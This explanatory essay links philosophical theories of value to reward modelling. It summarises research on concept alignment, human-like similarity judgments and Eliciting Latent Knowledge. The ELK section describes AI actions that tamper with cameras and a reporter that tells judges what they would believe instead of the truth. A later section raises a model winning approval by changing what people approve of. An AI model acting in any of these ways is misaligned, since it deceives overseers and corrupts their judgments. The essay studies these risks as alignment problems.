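| Red | It looks red | Standard perceivers | Standard viewing conditions |
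| Value, for Lewis | Desiring to desire it | "We", who may be many people or one | Imaginative acquaintance |
| Right action, for Smith | Desiring to do it | The agent | Deliberation by valid principles |
| Reward model's training data | Preferring one answer | Hired raters | Whatever time and information the raters had |

For colours, "normal" excludes cases like coloured lighting and colour blindness. Johnston insists that the definition must not use "whatever it takes" conditions. If "normal conditions" just meant those in which people see colours correctly, the definition would be empty, and a similar one would work for squares. Pettit suggests that speakers identify the right conditions by resolving disagreements. When something looks different to different people, they search for a disturbing factor and discount the appearances it affects. But there may be no single best condition.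 *Into the Rabbit Hole* describes two squares that reflect light in the same way, though most observers see one as darker.

"Ideal" is harder to define in a theory of value, because the definition has to exclude ignorance and poor reasoning without assuming which verdicts are right. Lewis's condition, vivid imagination, is definite, but it might not make a cruel person kind. Smith's condition rules out more bad verdicts, but only if there are valid principles that lead from facts to values. Smith accepts that if there are none, claims that an action is right are strictly false, unless we revise what we mean by "right". Choosing the principles because they give the right moral verdicts would again define ideal conditions as "whatever it takes" to reach those verdicts.

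Standard viewing conditions are also common, so most everyday colour judgments are good evidence of an object's colour. The conditions that Lewis and Smith describe are rare, so a reward model could predict its raters' judgments perfectly and still be wrong about what they would value under those conditions.

### What people understand and what they want

People's choices depend on what they think their options are, so a system that misunderstands how they see a situation can mistake their values. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who wants coffee. She prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building. She doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows will conclude that she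 prefers the restaurant.

Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard method for inferring preferences from behaviour, assumes that people correctly understand what their actions will do. It estimates P(R | ζ), the probability of a set of preferences R given the observed behaviour ζ. Rane and colleagues instead estimate P(R, T̃ | ζ), where T̃ is the person's possibly mistaken understanding of what each action will do.

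Suppose the observer initially thinks Alice is equally likely to prefer either place, and equally likely to know or not know about the building. Three of the four combinations would send her to the fast-food restaurant, and she prefers it in two of those three, so the probability that she prefers it is two-thirds. The standard method would give a probability of 1. If she later chooses a bakery on an open street over the same restaurant, the observer can infer that she prefers the bakery and didn't know about the building.

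Rane and colleagues tested both methods on simulated people walking through small grid mazes, where some blocks contained passable squares called notches. In the hardest case, the walker preferred a pink goal but didn't realise that notches were passable, so it reached the pink goal in only one of three mazes. The standard method inferred with high confidence that the walker preferred the yellow goal, while the joint method correctly identified the pink one.

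They also give a limit on how much worse the standard method can do:

difference in value ≤ [γ R_max / (1 − γ)²] × max ‖T − T̃‖₁

Here γ is the weight given to each later step relative to the one before, R_max is the largest reward, and T describes what actions really do. The formula is useful for small misunderstandings, but the simulations are better evidence about large ones. For example, with γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, the bracketed term is 90. Mistaking a notch for a wall gives a mismatch of 2, so the limit is 180, even though no two plans can differ by more than 20 in total value.

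In a further experiment, 100 people watched the same walks and judged what the walker understood and preferred. Their answers matched the joint method much better than the standard one. However, participants were asked directly whether the walker knew about notches, which may have prompted them to consider it. The joint method also needs a list of possible misunderstandings, which is easy to write for a maze but not for ordinary life. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that people and AI systems must share concepts before anyone can try to align their values. The maze experiments support the weaker claim that ignoring differences in concepts can cause serious errors about values.

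### Human-like similarity and moral judgments

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023), Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested whether a system learns human values more easily if it groups actions as people do. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper" and "Refuse to pay a taxi after it gives you a ride to work". Two hundred people rated how similar pairs of actions were. Another 200 rated the actions from 0 to 100 on ten qualities, including morality, honesty and fairness, with 20 people for each quality.

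The researchers then took similarity scores for the same actions from 20 language models and gave each set to a simple learning program. The program worked as follows:

1. In each of 1,000 rounds, choose one of ten actions drawn from a set of 25.
2. Receive a score close to people's average rating of that action.
3. Use the model's similarity scores to estimate the ratings of other actions.
4. After the last round, stop learning and choose among the 25 actions not yet seen.

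Suppose the program learns that stealing a quarter is 40 points worse than neutral. If its similarity score for stealing and refusing to pay the taxi is 0.8, it estimates that refusing to pay is 0.8 × 40 = 32 points worse than neutral, and avoids it. If the score is 0.1, perhaps because the descriptions share few words, the estimate is 4 points, and the program may refuse to pay.

Wynn and colleagues measured how closely each model's similarity scores matched people's, then correlated that match with the program's results. An action counted as bad if people rated it below 50.

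| Quality learned | Average rating, while learning | Bad actions, while learning | Average rating, new actions | Bad actions, new actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

Models with more human-like similarity scores mostly made better choices among new actions. Difficulty was the exception, perhaps because people differ so much in what they find difficult. The benefits during learning were smaller, and for morality the more human-like models chose slightly more bad actions. Wynn and colleagues explain that most of these fell just below the cutoff, while severely bad choices became rarer. With only 20 models, the smaller correlations are weak evidence.

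Two further tests make it more likely that the similarity scores themselves mattered. Every model's results improved as its scores were moved gradually towards human scores. Replacing the human scores with ones based on the length of each description increased the number of immoral choices among new actions from about 18 to 438 in 1,000 rounds.

It is less clear whether human-like representations help a system learn values it doesn't already have. People may rate two actions as similar partly because both are wrong, so the similarity scores may already contain moral judgments. When the researchers asked nine chat models to choose actions directly, most averaged less than one immoral choice. The correlation between human-like similarity and average rating was only 0.1.

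The new actions also came from the same list as the old ones, and nobody searched for actions that the program would get wrong. Image classifiers that did well on average on ordinary photographs still failed when people searched for their errors. Salvatore and colleagues warn that aligning AI with human intentions and values may be even harder than solving adversarial examples, because it too requires good behaviour across an exponentially large space of inputs. They have no experiment on values, but the warning is reasonable. Image labels are easy to collect and people mostly agree on them, yet attacks still make even the most robust classifiers mislabel many pictures.

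### When the model knows more than its judges

Human judgment is also a poor target when a model has information that its judges lack. The networks that can predict a patient's sex from an eye photograph are a mild case, because researchers can check the answer against medical records. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a harder case, in which a model predicts what cameras will show and a planning program uses those predictions to find actions whose results look good. Some of those actions may look good only because they tamper with the cameras. The model may have information about the tampering that never appears on screen, and the problem is how to train it to report that information honestly.

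One approach is to train a second network, a reporter, to answer questions using the model's internal activity. But a reporter could do well in training either by reporting what is true or by reporting what a person watching the screen would believe.

Suppose a camera is pointed at a painting in a museum, and people watch 1,000 recordings and say whether the painting is still there. In 20 of the recordings, a thief has taken the painting and put a photograph of it in front of the camera, so people wrongly say yes. A reporter that answers correctly matches 980 of the human answers, while one that predicts people's beliefs matches all 1,000, so training favours the second. If the researchers find and remove the 20 mistakes, training no longer favours either reporter, but the two will still disagree the next time a thief fools the people watching.

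Consistency training would not separate the two reporters, because each can give the same answer however the question is worded. Better judges would help, and researchers have proposed helping people check more answers by giving them AI assistants or having AI systems debate in front of them. The reporters can still differ wherever the model has information that the assisted judges miss.

The honest reporter also matches idealised human judgment, meaning what people would believe if they had all the model's information. This works as a definition, but it doesn't solve the training problem, because nobody can collect answers from people who have all that information.

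### Where the comparison with perception fails

People nearly always agree on whether an ordinary photograph shows a cat, but they often disagree about whether it is wrong to lie to spare someone's feelings. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls this lack of convergence a recurring problem for theories like Lewis's. Lewis can narrow "we" to fewer people, or even to the speaker alone. But then two people who seem to disagree about lying may both be right, each about their own values. Averaging people's ratings doesn't resolve such disagreements and can hide them. An average of 50 could mean that everyone is indifferent, or that half the raters chose 0 and the other half 100.

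People usually come closer to agreement about a photograph when they look at it longer, but moral reflection can change a judgment that everyone once shared. Different arguments might also lead the same person to different moral conclusions. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) describes values as abstract and changing, and recommends monitoring AI systems throughout their lifetimes.

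Attitudes can also change for the worse. Yates discusses Simon Blackburn's objection that if everyone came to approve of mistreating animals, it would still be impermissible, and people would have become worse. A common reply is to fix the standard to people as they are now, so that later changes in attitude don't change what is good. Peter Railton objects that this could also rule out legitimate change. In his example, people in the distant future reproduce by cloning and no longer care about biological kinship. A man sharing a taxi with an unknown relative and a stranger would get more out of talking to the stranger, but if today's attitudes set the standard, it might still be better for him to talk to the relative.

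This dispute has a practical counterpart in AI. Altering a photograph of a cat doesn't change people's concept of a cat, but a language model trained to win approval might win it by changing what people approve of. Using today's judgments as a fixed standard would remove that incentive, but it would also preserve today's moral mistakes. Updating the standard would allow moral progress, but developers would need more than approval to tell progress from manipulation.

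Values might also be independent of human responses, more like shapes than colours. Human judgment would then be evidence of what is valuable but wouldn't make it valuable. *Are Moral Qualities Response-dependent?* (Cuneo, 2001) explains an intermediate view, held by John McDowell, which compares values to colours but describes them as dispositions to elicit *merited* responses in appropriate agents. Counting how many people respond in a certain way cannot show whether the response is merited.

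Developers can collect ratings without deciding between these views, but the choice matters if a future model's output contradicts what nearly everyone believes about, say, how we treat animals. On Lewis's view, the output is right only if, under ideal conditions, we would come to share the values it expresses, but if values are independent of our responses, it could be right regardless.
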